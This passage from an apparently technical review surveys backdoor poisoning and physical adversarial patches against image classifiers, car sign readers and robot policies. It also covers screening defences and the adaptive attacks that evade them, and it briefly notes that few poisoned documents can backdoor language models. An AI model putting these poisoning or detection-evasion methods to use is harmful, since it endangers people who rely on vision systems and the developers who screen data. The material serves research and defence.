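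The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues leaves no visible patch in the training data, and the secret patch still works at random positions on new images. However, according to *Sleeper Agent* (2021), the attack is not effective on models trained from scratch. This is probably because the attacker copies the internal responses of one particular trained network, and a network that starts from random weights will develop different ones. *Sleeper Agent* presents a hidden-trigger attack that does work on such models. While preparing the poison, the attacker periodically retrains a stand-in for the victim's model, so that the poison suits a network that has already begun to learn from it.

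Captions gathered from the web get even less scrutiny than labels. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that learn to match pictures with their captions. They added a small patch to various pictures and gave them captions that mentioned the target class. With 300 altered pairs in a dataset of 3 million (0.01%), the patch made the trained model misclassify new images. This result does not show whether an attacker could get those pairs into a real web collection.

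### Size, rate and position

The early experiments differ in so many ways at once that their success rates say little about what makes a trigger work.

| Experiment | Data and network | Poisoned images | Trigger | Clean accuracy (honest model) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, one digit to another | MNIST, small convolutional network | 10% was the lowest rate charted | One pixel of 784 | 99.3–99.6% (99.5%) | At least 99.9% |
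| Gu and colleagues, stop sign to speed limit | 8,612 US traffic-sign images, object detector | Not reported | Yellow square, size of a sticky note | 89.3% (90.0%) | 90.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, one photograph | About 600,000 face images, DeepID | 5 | A whole photograph | 97.5–97.9% (97.8%) | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, random pattern | The same | 115 | Whole image, 20% strength in training and 50% at run time | 97.8% (97.8%) | 97.4% |

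In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained about 11,000 poisoned models, varying the factors one by one and in combination. They took four standard networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs and retrained the final layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The trigger was a square whose sides measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's sides, so it covered between 0.16% and 0.64% of the image. The poisoning rate also varied fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%.

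Over these equal ranges, the square's size mattered more than the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging the square's sides from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. With the largest square, the poisoning rate made almost no difference. Strength also matters more than rate in the budget curves for networks that learn their features, although most of the networks here had frozen features. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. It fell by about two points for the ResNet on TinyImageNet, the most accurate model on the hardest of the three datasets.

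The best position for the patch depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in a corner than in the middle, where they overlap the digit or object. On TinyImageNet, squares in the middle succeeded, while those in the corners mostly failed. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre, but they did not test this. Colour also mattered, sometimes simply because the patch was invisible. A black square in the black corner of an MNIST image leaves the image unchanged, so the model has no patch to learn.

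These failures are informative because in most attack experiments, the experimenters report a patch that they chose and that worked. The datasets are usually small and public, and the experimenters paste the same pixels into the training and test images. Such an experiment can show that a backdoor is possible under those conditions, but not how likely a real attacker, who may not know the victim's data or how the victim crops and resizes images, would be to choose a patch that works. For example, an attacker who chose a small corner patch after practising on CIFAR-10 would have had almost no success with it on TinyImageNet.

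Moving the patch after training can also disable it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a patch in one place and tested them with it in another, as part of *BackdoorBench*, a standard set of tests covering many attacks and defences. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Mirroring the training images could produce this pattern, but it did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

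Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10% on four datasets and four networks. Attacks generally succeeded more often at higher poisoning rates if the victim used no defence. When the victim fine-tuned the trained model on a small set of clean images, the attack success rate often rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply.

At a 5% poisoning rate, a model poisoned with the attack of Turner and colleagues already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed its weights and left the backdoor in place. At 10%, the model classified only 92% of them correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights much more and removed most of the backdoor. An attacker who expects a defence may therefore do better with less poison. The plain patch of Gu and colleagues was among the easiest attacks to remove, so its high success rates apply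 when the victim does not try to remove it.

Wu and colleagues also compared how fast networks learn poisoned and clean examples. Networks usually learned the poisoned examples first, as Li and Liu's analysis predicts for a strong trigger. With Gu and colleagues' small patch, however, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually worked well. Wu and colleagues think this happened because random changes to the training images often obscured the patch. A defence that looks for the examples a network learns first could therefore miss even this attack, the simplest one.

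### The complexity of the model

A simple model may be unable to learn the attacker's rule along with the ordinary task. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured this by introducing the poison gradually. They trained each classifier to minimise

L(clean examples) + βL(poisoned examples) + λΩ(w)

where L is the loss and Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights w. A larger λ keeps the classifier simpler. They raised β from 0, which ignores the poison, to 1, which counts it in full, and recorded the loss on patched test images at each step. The faster this loss falls, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor.

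The test tasks each had two classes, such as 7 against 1 in MNIST, with 1,500 training images and, in the main comparisons, 10% poison. Cinà and colleagues wanted patched images of each class to be misclassified as the other. A patch can push a linear classifier's output in only one direction, so they gave each class its own patch. They found a range of settings in which a classifier classified clean images accurately but ignored the patch. Doubling the patch's sides, from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST, narrowed that range. Developers can therefore gain some protection by choosing a simpler model, but an attacker can remove that protection with a larger patch.

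For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues used a pattern spread over the whole image, so their numbers may not apply to patches. They trained two ResNets on ten classes of photographs, with 5% of the training data poisoned. After 10 passes through the data, the attack succeeded 42% of the time on ResNet-18 and 72% on the larger ResNet-50. After 50 passes, the rates were 53% and 81%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 96% for the least vulnerable of these four models to 99% for the most vulnerable, so a developer choosing the most accurate model would have chosen the one easiest to attack.

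Cinà and colleagues had proposed the initial slope of the learning curve as a quick test of vulnerability. The slope was above 0.99 for all of these networks, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so it could hardly distinguish between them.

The results of Abad and colleagues also link vulnerability to capacity, but less clearly. VGG, the network with the most neurons, was usually the easiest to poison. AlexNet was almost immune when they retrained only its last layer, but began to learn the backdoor when they retrained its last three. They conclude that training from scratch makes poisoning easier, although every network they tested started from pretrained weights. They suspect that AlexNet's resistance is related to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but leave this for later work.

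### When the patch is redundant

A high attack success rate does not prove that the model learned the patch. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) poisoned a small convolutional network that identifies vehicles from street recordings. The network receives each recording as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other. Of about 9,600 clips, 84% were of cars and fewer than 3% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and pasted a white 12 by 12 pixel square into the corner of each spectrogram.

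The poisoned network labelled 94.87% of trucks as cars, both with and without the patch. Relabelling without any patch gave about 96%. The training set held only about 182 trucks, so the 48 altered clips were 26% of the class, and Dahme concludes that the network could no longer learn a usable representation of trucks. Overall accuracy was 87.4%, against 87.6% for the clean model. Losing a whole class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test clips, so the loss of a rare class is hard to see in the total.

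Changing 48 labels may not explain all this damage. About 134 correctly labelled trucks remained in training, which is not obviously too few when 182 had been enough. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, far more than the reported drop. The clean model scored only slightly above the roughly 84% that a model would get by calling every clip a car, so it may have recognised few trucks to begin with, although Dahme puts its rate of mistaking trucks for cars at about zero. Dahme also lists 192 relabelled trucks for the run with 2% poison, more than the training set contained.

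The experiment still shows why the success rate on patched inputs should be compared with the rate on unpatched inputs. If the two are equal, the attacker has damaged a class rather than planted a backdoor. Checking the accuracy of each class would catch such damage but could miss a working backdoor.

In most image experiments, the amount of clean data is fixed, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together, and the results cannot separate their effects. Souly and colleagues separated these effects in language models. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

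In principle, clean data could even help an attacker. If a training set includes clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, the model might learn from the contrast to produce the bad behaviour only when the trigger is present. A developer who suspects poisoning and adds more clean data could then make the backdoor stronger and harder to notice.

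## Tests with printed patches, robots and commercial products

In most of the laboratory experiments, software pasted exactly the same pixels into every image. A printed patch reaches the model in an altered form because the printer shifts its colours, the camera adds blur and noise, and the patch's apparent size and angle change whenever the camera moves. In a commercial product, other software around the model may also override a brief mistake. Printed patches have still worked well against models that the attacker could study in detail, but much less often against the sign readers in ordinary cars. The evidence about planted triggers comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves.

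### One patch for many images

Brown and colleagues allowed for this variation when they designed their patch. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image that results from turning or resizing a patch p by a transformation t and pasting it onto an image x at location l. They searched for the patch that maximises

E[log P(target label given A(p, x, l, t))]

where P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label, and E averages over random images, locations and transformations. Because the images vary, the patch can't depend on anything in one particular background.

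The logarithm heavily penalises a patch that fails completely on some images. Suppose an uneven patch gets a probability of 0.98 on half the images and 0.01 on the rest, while a steady patch gets 0.4 on all of them. The uneven patch has the higher average probability, but the search selects the steady one because its average logarithm is −0.9, against −2.3 for the uneven patch.

A photograph of a printed copy shows the patch at a new size and angle against a new background, which is the kind of variation the search covered. In the demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the table also had a printed sticker on it, VGG16 changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

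Brown and colleagues tried the sticker in other scenes too, but they report no overall success rate for printed copies. VGG16 was also one of the five networks they used to design the patch. A phone app from another developer was harder to fool, and was affected only when the sticker filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not adjusted the colours for printing. They also had not used the app's model to design the patch, so the test can't separate the effect of printing from the effect of an unfamiliar model.

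### A single pixel

The smallest possible patch is one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a position and colour that would make a classifier mislabel a given image. They used only the probabilities the classifier returned, and each search could test about 40,000 trial images.

The one-pixel attack fooled three networks on 64% to 73% of images from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle, counting any wrong label as a success. That version includes images with added blur, rotation and bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 images, with tighter limits on the attack, the rates were 23% to 35%. Brown and colleagues' remark that a single pixel fools the classifier on most images is therefore true only of the Kaggle version. On larger photographs (227 by 227 pixels), the attack fooled an older network, AlexNet, 16%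 of the time, with an average confidence in the wrong label of only 23%.

One pixel makes up about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of the larger photographs. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) also describe the weakness as more pronounced at low resolution in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, which covers 32 studies. They criticise the field's reliance on toy benchmarks, but write that changing one pixel can reliably cause confident errors. That claim is hard to reconcile with Su and colleagues' results on larger photographs.

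There seems to be no published test of a printed one-pixel attack, but such an attack would very probably fail. If a stop sign about 76 cm wide exactly fills a 32 by 32 image, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of its width. An attacker could stick a dot of that size on the sign, but it would line up with a single pixel only from certain camera positions. If the pixel grid moved half a pixel across and half a pixel down, the dot would cover a quarter of each of four pixels, so each would change by at most a quarter of the intended amount.

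The rest of the image would change too, and the attacker chose the pixel for one exact image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printouts by hand and deliberately did not control the light, distance or angle carefully, because such variation can destroy an alteration that depends on exact pixel values. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues add that a camera may not register very small changes and that printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

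### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues accounted for these difficulties when they searched for stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They used photographs of real signs at various distances and angles, and they penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The finished stickers were black and white and looked like graffiti or abstract art, so a passer-by might not find them suspicious. Unlike Brown and colleagues' patch, the stickers were tailored to one kind of object. The researchers had built the two classifiers they attacked and had full access to them.

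The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit in all 15 photographs on a classifier of American signs, and in 12 of 15 on a classifier trained mostly on German signs. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked in 10 of 15. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames on the American classifier and 87.5% on the other.

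The researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand, so these classifiers did not have to find it in the scene. When the cropping was less precise, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the other. At least 90% of the signs still received some wrong label.

A car has to find the sign, so it needs a detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on images and videos from an early version of the sticker experiments. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

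Lu and colleagues suspected that such patterns fail because detectors rarely place the box exactly around the sign, so the pattern shifts within it. They also pointed out that the attacked classifiers saw only 32 by 32 pixels, which may make a small change matter more. They did not test either explanation. The stickers were designed for classifiers, and Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version fooled a detector. The early failure shows that an attack on one kind of system may not work on another, but it doesn't show that detectors are safe.

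### Traffic-sign readers in commercial cars

The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The result comes from one car, so other cars may not have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024.

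The researchers studied hiding attacks, in which stickers stop a car from recognising a real sign. Manufacturers keep their recognition models secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using public stand-in models, then tested them on the cars. They chose three published attacks, RP2 (by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE, which had already worked when transferred from one academic model to another.

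One of the four cars recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and the other three recognised only one kind each, which made five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with three attacks and two stand-in models, making 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine, at 5 miles per hour.

| Attack | Success on other academic models, according to its original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
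|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were on the stop-sign function of the same car, where the stickers hid the sign in all three runs. An attack's earlier results on academic models poorly predicted whether it would work in these tests. FTE had the best earlier results, including a reported success on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed every time here.

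The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. On the academic models, the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals or better, so mistakes in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the failures.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a likely reason in how the cars store detected signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These systems store a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, so a single detection anywhere on the approach can defeat a hiding attack.

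Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, and stickers have a 90% chance of hiding it each time. Averaging over frames would give a 90% success rate, but the chance of hiding the sign all 20 times is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Repeated chances help an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign. If the car detects that sign only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so real chances are not independent, and the gap between the per-frame and overall rates would be smaller.

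Wang, Xie and colleagues re-evaluated earlier attacks using a measure that takes this memory into account. Some that had scored between about 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks, so they don't show how well the cars resist false signs.

The low success rate must have causes besides memory, because the car that did not remember signs resisted every attack and both successes came on a car that did. Differences between the stand-in models and the cars' own models probably matter too. The slow speed may also have made it harder to hide a sign than it would be in traffic, because the camera had more chances to detect it. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 5 seconds at 25.

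The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, so the true share may well be smaller.

### Robots that follow instructions

Recent tests have moved from signs to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Mistakes can grow in these systems because each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

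Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed a patch 18 cm square and stood it in the workspace of a real robot arm, facing the camera. The arm ran OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model. It put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without the patch and in 12% with it. On a task of moving a toy tiger between two bowls, success fell from 58% to 8%. The attacker sees only the beginning of the robot's run but needs some information from inside the model, so the result doesn't extend to a fully closed product.

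These physical trials did not compare the patches with an ordinary printed picture of the same size. Any strange object in the workspace might confuse a robot, and simulations suggest this effect is substantial. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimised patches on one robot policy (a model that chooses a robot's actions) and tested them in simulation on that policy and four others. They also tested a patch with random colours. Each figure below is the share of 400 simulated runs in which the robot completed its task.

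| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Two optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to design the patches) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% and 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% and 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% and 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% and 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% and 26.0% |

The random patch lowered success by 7 to 33 percentage points. The optimised patches lowered it much more on every policy, including the four that were not used to design them. If random patches have a similar effect on real robots, they would explain only part of the 50- and 60-point drops that Wang, Han and colleagues measured.

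The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. In the main tests, it lay beneath an object that the robot had to handle. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patches elsewhere on the table, the robot's success rate rose to between 50% and 91%, depending on the policy and location. On FastWAM, even the random patch beneath the object did more harm than an optimised patch elsewhere on the table.

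An attacker can use this dependence on position to choose which part of a task fails. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patches from beneath one object to beneath the other, without changing their content. The robots completed 17 of 600 runs. In nearly nine out of ten failures, they correctly handled the object that had no patch beneath it. This test had no random patch for comparison, so part of the effect may come from having anything unusual on the table under an object. Liu and colleagues also report that printed copies of the patches disrupted real robots.

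In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot take an action chosen by the attacker, rather than just fail at its task. They made patches that looked like natural pictures and tested a printed one on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, carried on when they removed it and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, but the researchers report no success rate for the physical test.

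Their headline success rates of 79% to 100% come from simulation. One set of results is headed "physical" because the researchers made those patches with a model trained on real-robot data, but they tested the patches in a simulator. They also count every failed task as a successful attack, so OpenVLA has an "attack success rate" of 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture. Patches made without access to the model's internals reached 79.3% and 86.0%, so optimising them added roughly 40 to 46 points over the harmless picture.

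The attack also depended on the patch's size and the attacker's access to the model. With full access to OpenVLA, patches covering 1% or less of the simulated image had a modest effect, while those covering 2% and 5% reached 77% and 99%. When the attacker could see only the model's chosen actions, making one patch took about 205,000 queries. A company offering a robot model online could notice that many queries, but someone with a private copy could run them unobserved.

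### Distorted distances and a patterned car

A pattern can also disrupt the measurement of distance. Many vehicles and robots use stereo cameras, a pair of cameras that view the same scene from slightly different positions. Software matches each point in one image with the same point in the other and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

Z = fB/d

where B is the gap between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels and d is the shift in pixels. With cameras 12 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 12 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

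Repeated stripes make the matching ambiguous because each stripe looks like the next. If the stripes are 4 pixels apart and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 16 pixels instead of 12. The object then seems to be 7.5 metres away. An error in the opposite direction would put it at 15 metres.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind the vehicle underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers also found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

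The danger on a public road is hard to judge because the university's September announcement contains no success rates and the tests on a real vehicle took place at a controlled facility. However, a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker, and the weakness doesn't depend on a model having learned from bad data. The camera records the stripes correctly, but they don't contain enough information to identify the right match. For conventional algorithms, the team's defence recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from selecting a wrong distance, treating one part of the image as unreliable while using the rest.

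In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a surveillance camera made by Flock, whose products read licence plates. The pattern was meant to stop the software from recognising the car, which would still appear in the recording. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen's conclusion: "We proved it was effective."

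TechSpot's report gives no figures for the test on the Flock camera, not even the number of times the car passed. It also doesn't state whether the software recognised the same car without the pattern, or whether it could still read the plate. Swearingen also reported defeating all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, some of which he linked to commercial surveillance systems. The tests on traffic-sign readers show why success on public software is weak evidence about a finished product. The pattern also covered the whole car, so even a clear success would reveal little about small patches.

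### Physical objects as triggers

All these patterns work on models whose training the attacker didn't tamper with. A planted trigger has an advantage in the physical world, because the attacker can train the model to respond to an object that a camera picks up easily. Most early poisoning experiments didn't test this. Chen and colleagues, for example, added purple sunglasses to images digitally.

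Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used seven real objects as backdoor triggers for face-recognition models. They collected 3,205 images of ten volunteers in varied conditions. They found that the backdoors can be highly successful if the attacker configures them carefully to deal with the limits of physical objects. Unlike a square in the corner of an image file, a worn object changes its apparent shape as the head turns and can hide part of the face.

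Four leading defences against digital triggers failed against these objects because, Wenger and colleagues explain, physical objects break the defences' core assumptions. Good results against pasted squares may therefore give false confidence that a defence will also work against a pair of glasses. The study had ten volunteers, too few to show how the attack would perform in a system that has to tell thousands of people apart. Using a common accessory as the trigger is also riskier for an attacker than using a secret square, because innocent people might wear the accessory and reveal the backdoor.

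### Getting poison into real training data

Carlini and Terzis's experiment with captioned pictures did not settle how an attacker would get poisoned examples into a real dataset collected from the web. Carlini and other colleagues studied this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Some very large datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer later downloads the pictures. The content at those addresses may change after someone compiles the list and before a developer uses it. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by taking over expired web domains. An attacker can also edit a site that anyone can change, such as Wikipedia, just before the site produces a scheduled copy. The copy will still contain the edit even if an editor soon reverses it on the site.

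They conclude that an attacker could alter a substantial part of such a dataset at reasonable cost, and they propose inexpensive defences. Their work removes one reason to think that poisoning is only a laboratory problem. However, a developer may still filter out the altered pictures, and the attacker usually can't check whether the finished model learned the trigger.

### The record of real incidents

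None of the studies described so far reports an outside attacker planting a patch trigger in a deployed model. The researchers who reported backdoored image models had poisoned the models themselves, and NIST's list of real poisoning cases contains no image patches.

This is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. Because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean inputs, a model's owner has little reason to look for one. If someone used the trigger, the owner might record the result as an ordinary mistake.

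Attackers may also have easier ways to achieve their goal. Someone who can put stickers on a stop sign can cover it completely, which would deceive human drivers as well. A planted trigger is more useful where a person checks the scene or where the attacker needs to look normal, as when someone wearing ordinary glasses walks past a face-recognition camera.

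## Experiments on finding poisoned examples in a training set

A developer who trains their own model can search the data for altered examples. Checking every image by eye is impractical in a large dataset, and a single odd pixel in a photograph can pass for dirt or cloud. Most screening methods therefore first train a network on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, and then examine how it represents each training example. The developer removes the suspicious examples and trains a new network on the rest.

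### The direction of greatest variation

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a late layer produces, called a representation, captures the patterns that the network uses to choose a label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison in these representations with the following steps:

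1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(x) of each.
3. Subtract the average representation from each one, which centres them on zero.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each example by ((R(x) − average) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
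6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. A developer who expects at most 250 poisoned examples removes 375, or one and a half times as many.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The method works because a group of unusual examples increases the variance of the class's representations in one direction. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance Δ from the average clean one. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages. If Δ is large enough, the direction of greatest variance roughly follows that line.

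Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated when Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With 10% poison, Δ must be at least 7.7σ, and the gap then adds 5.4σ² to the variance. With 1% poison, Δ must be at least 24σ. The proof allows some errors. In a class of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, it guarantees a cut-off with more than 90 of the poisoned examples above it, but up to 90 clean ones may also be above it.

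The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned examples, because ordinary images within a class vary too much. Because the trigger predicts the attacker's label well, training amplifies it.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images marked with a pixel, an X or an L. With 250, the attacks in their main results succeeded 74% to 99.8% of the time. After screening and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the mistake the attacker wanted by chance.

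The screening missed more poison when the backdoor was weak. In the run where the attack had succeeded 74% of the time, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, and in a run with 83% success, 24 remained. In every run with success above 98%, the method removed all the poisoned images. It removed 375 images from each of ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed were clean. Accuracy on clean test images still stayed between 92% and 93%.

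### Two clusters in one class

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. They record the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training example, sort these records by label, and compress each one to ten numbers using a technique for finding independent sources of variation. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters, placing each example with the nearer of two centres.

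K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poison. One rule compares their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.

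The most reliable way to check a suspect cluster was to train another network without it and use that network to classify the cluster's images. If an attacker has relabelled patched 4s as 5s, a network that never trained on them will classify most of them as 4s. A person can also look at the images. In one test, a mosaic of images labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with sticky notes on them.

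With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. Clustering the raw MNIST pixels was only 58.6% accurate at 10% poison, which is worse than the 90% accuracy of calling every image clean.

All these tests used mislabelled images with a fixed trigger. The retraining rule depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels, so a clean-label attack could evade it.

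### Poison that blends in

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned and clean examples of a class are separated in the network's representations. We can expect this because the network's response to the trigger must outweigh its response to everything else in the picture, and because the network can learn the trigger as a separate rule that has little to do with the ordinary task.

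An early exception was the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues. They tested spectral signatures on it by giving the method the poisoned class, which held 100 poisoned images and about 800 clean ones, and having it select 135. For most pairs of classes, it selected no poisoned images. A random choice would have included about 15, so the poisoned images must have been less unusual than the clean ones along the direction the method used. Guo and colleagues give another example, a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, which leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated for clustering.

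In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately weaken the separation between poisoned and clean representations. Their attacker adds the trigger to some training images but leaves the correct labels on part of them. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the picture, which keeps the two kinds of representation closer together. Because this also weakens the backdoor, the attacker plants faint and varied versions of the trigger in the training set and shows a stronger one at run time.

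The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the training set. The table compares the attack with a plain patch under four screening methods. SCAn and SPECTRE, both from 2021, model the ordinary variation within a class more carefully than their predecessors.

| Screening method | Plain patch: poison found | Adaptive patch: poison found | Adaptive attack success after screening |
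|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0% | 94.8% |

Without screening, the adaptive attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, so the four methods barely affected it. Activation clustering also found none of the poison in a non-adaptive attack that used a faint pattern blended over the whole image as its trigger.

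The attack became much easier to detect when it used 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150. Qi and colleagues also found that someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still see a difference between them and the clean images. A defender does not have that knowledge, but since the difference exists, a better method might still find the poisoned images.

### A trigger or a natural feature

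Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can find triggers in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. The hats worked as a trigger, but a dataset might easily contain cats in hats without any attacker.

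The experiments also revealed a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball" because of the images it had been trained on. Statistically, a planted hat and a natural tennis ball are both patterns in some of the training images that predict a label.

These examples are not a formal proof, but other evidence supports them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for trigger-like patterns in clean models and tested activation clustering on images that carried them. Many sets of purely clean images got higher silhouette scores than sets that included the triggered ones. The argument also applies only to detection from the data itself, so a reliable record of who supplied each picture could expose the hats even if no statistical test could.

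Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average output on images with the feature when exactly k other images with it are in the training set. The output here is the score for the image's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is then

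s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example of the feature helps the model with the others. A few extra pictures of a rare dog breed help a great deal with that breed, while a few extra pictures with grass in them change very little.

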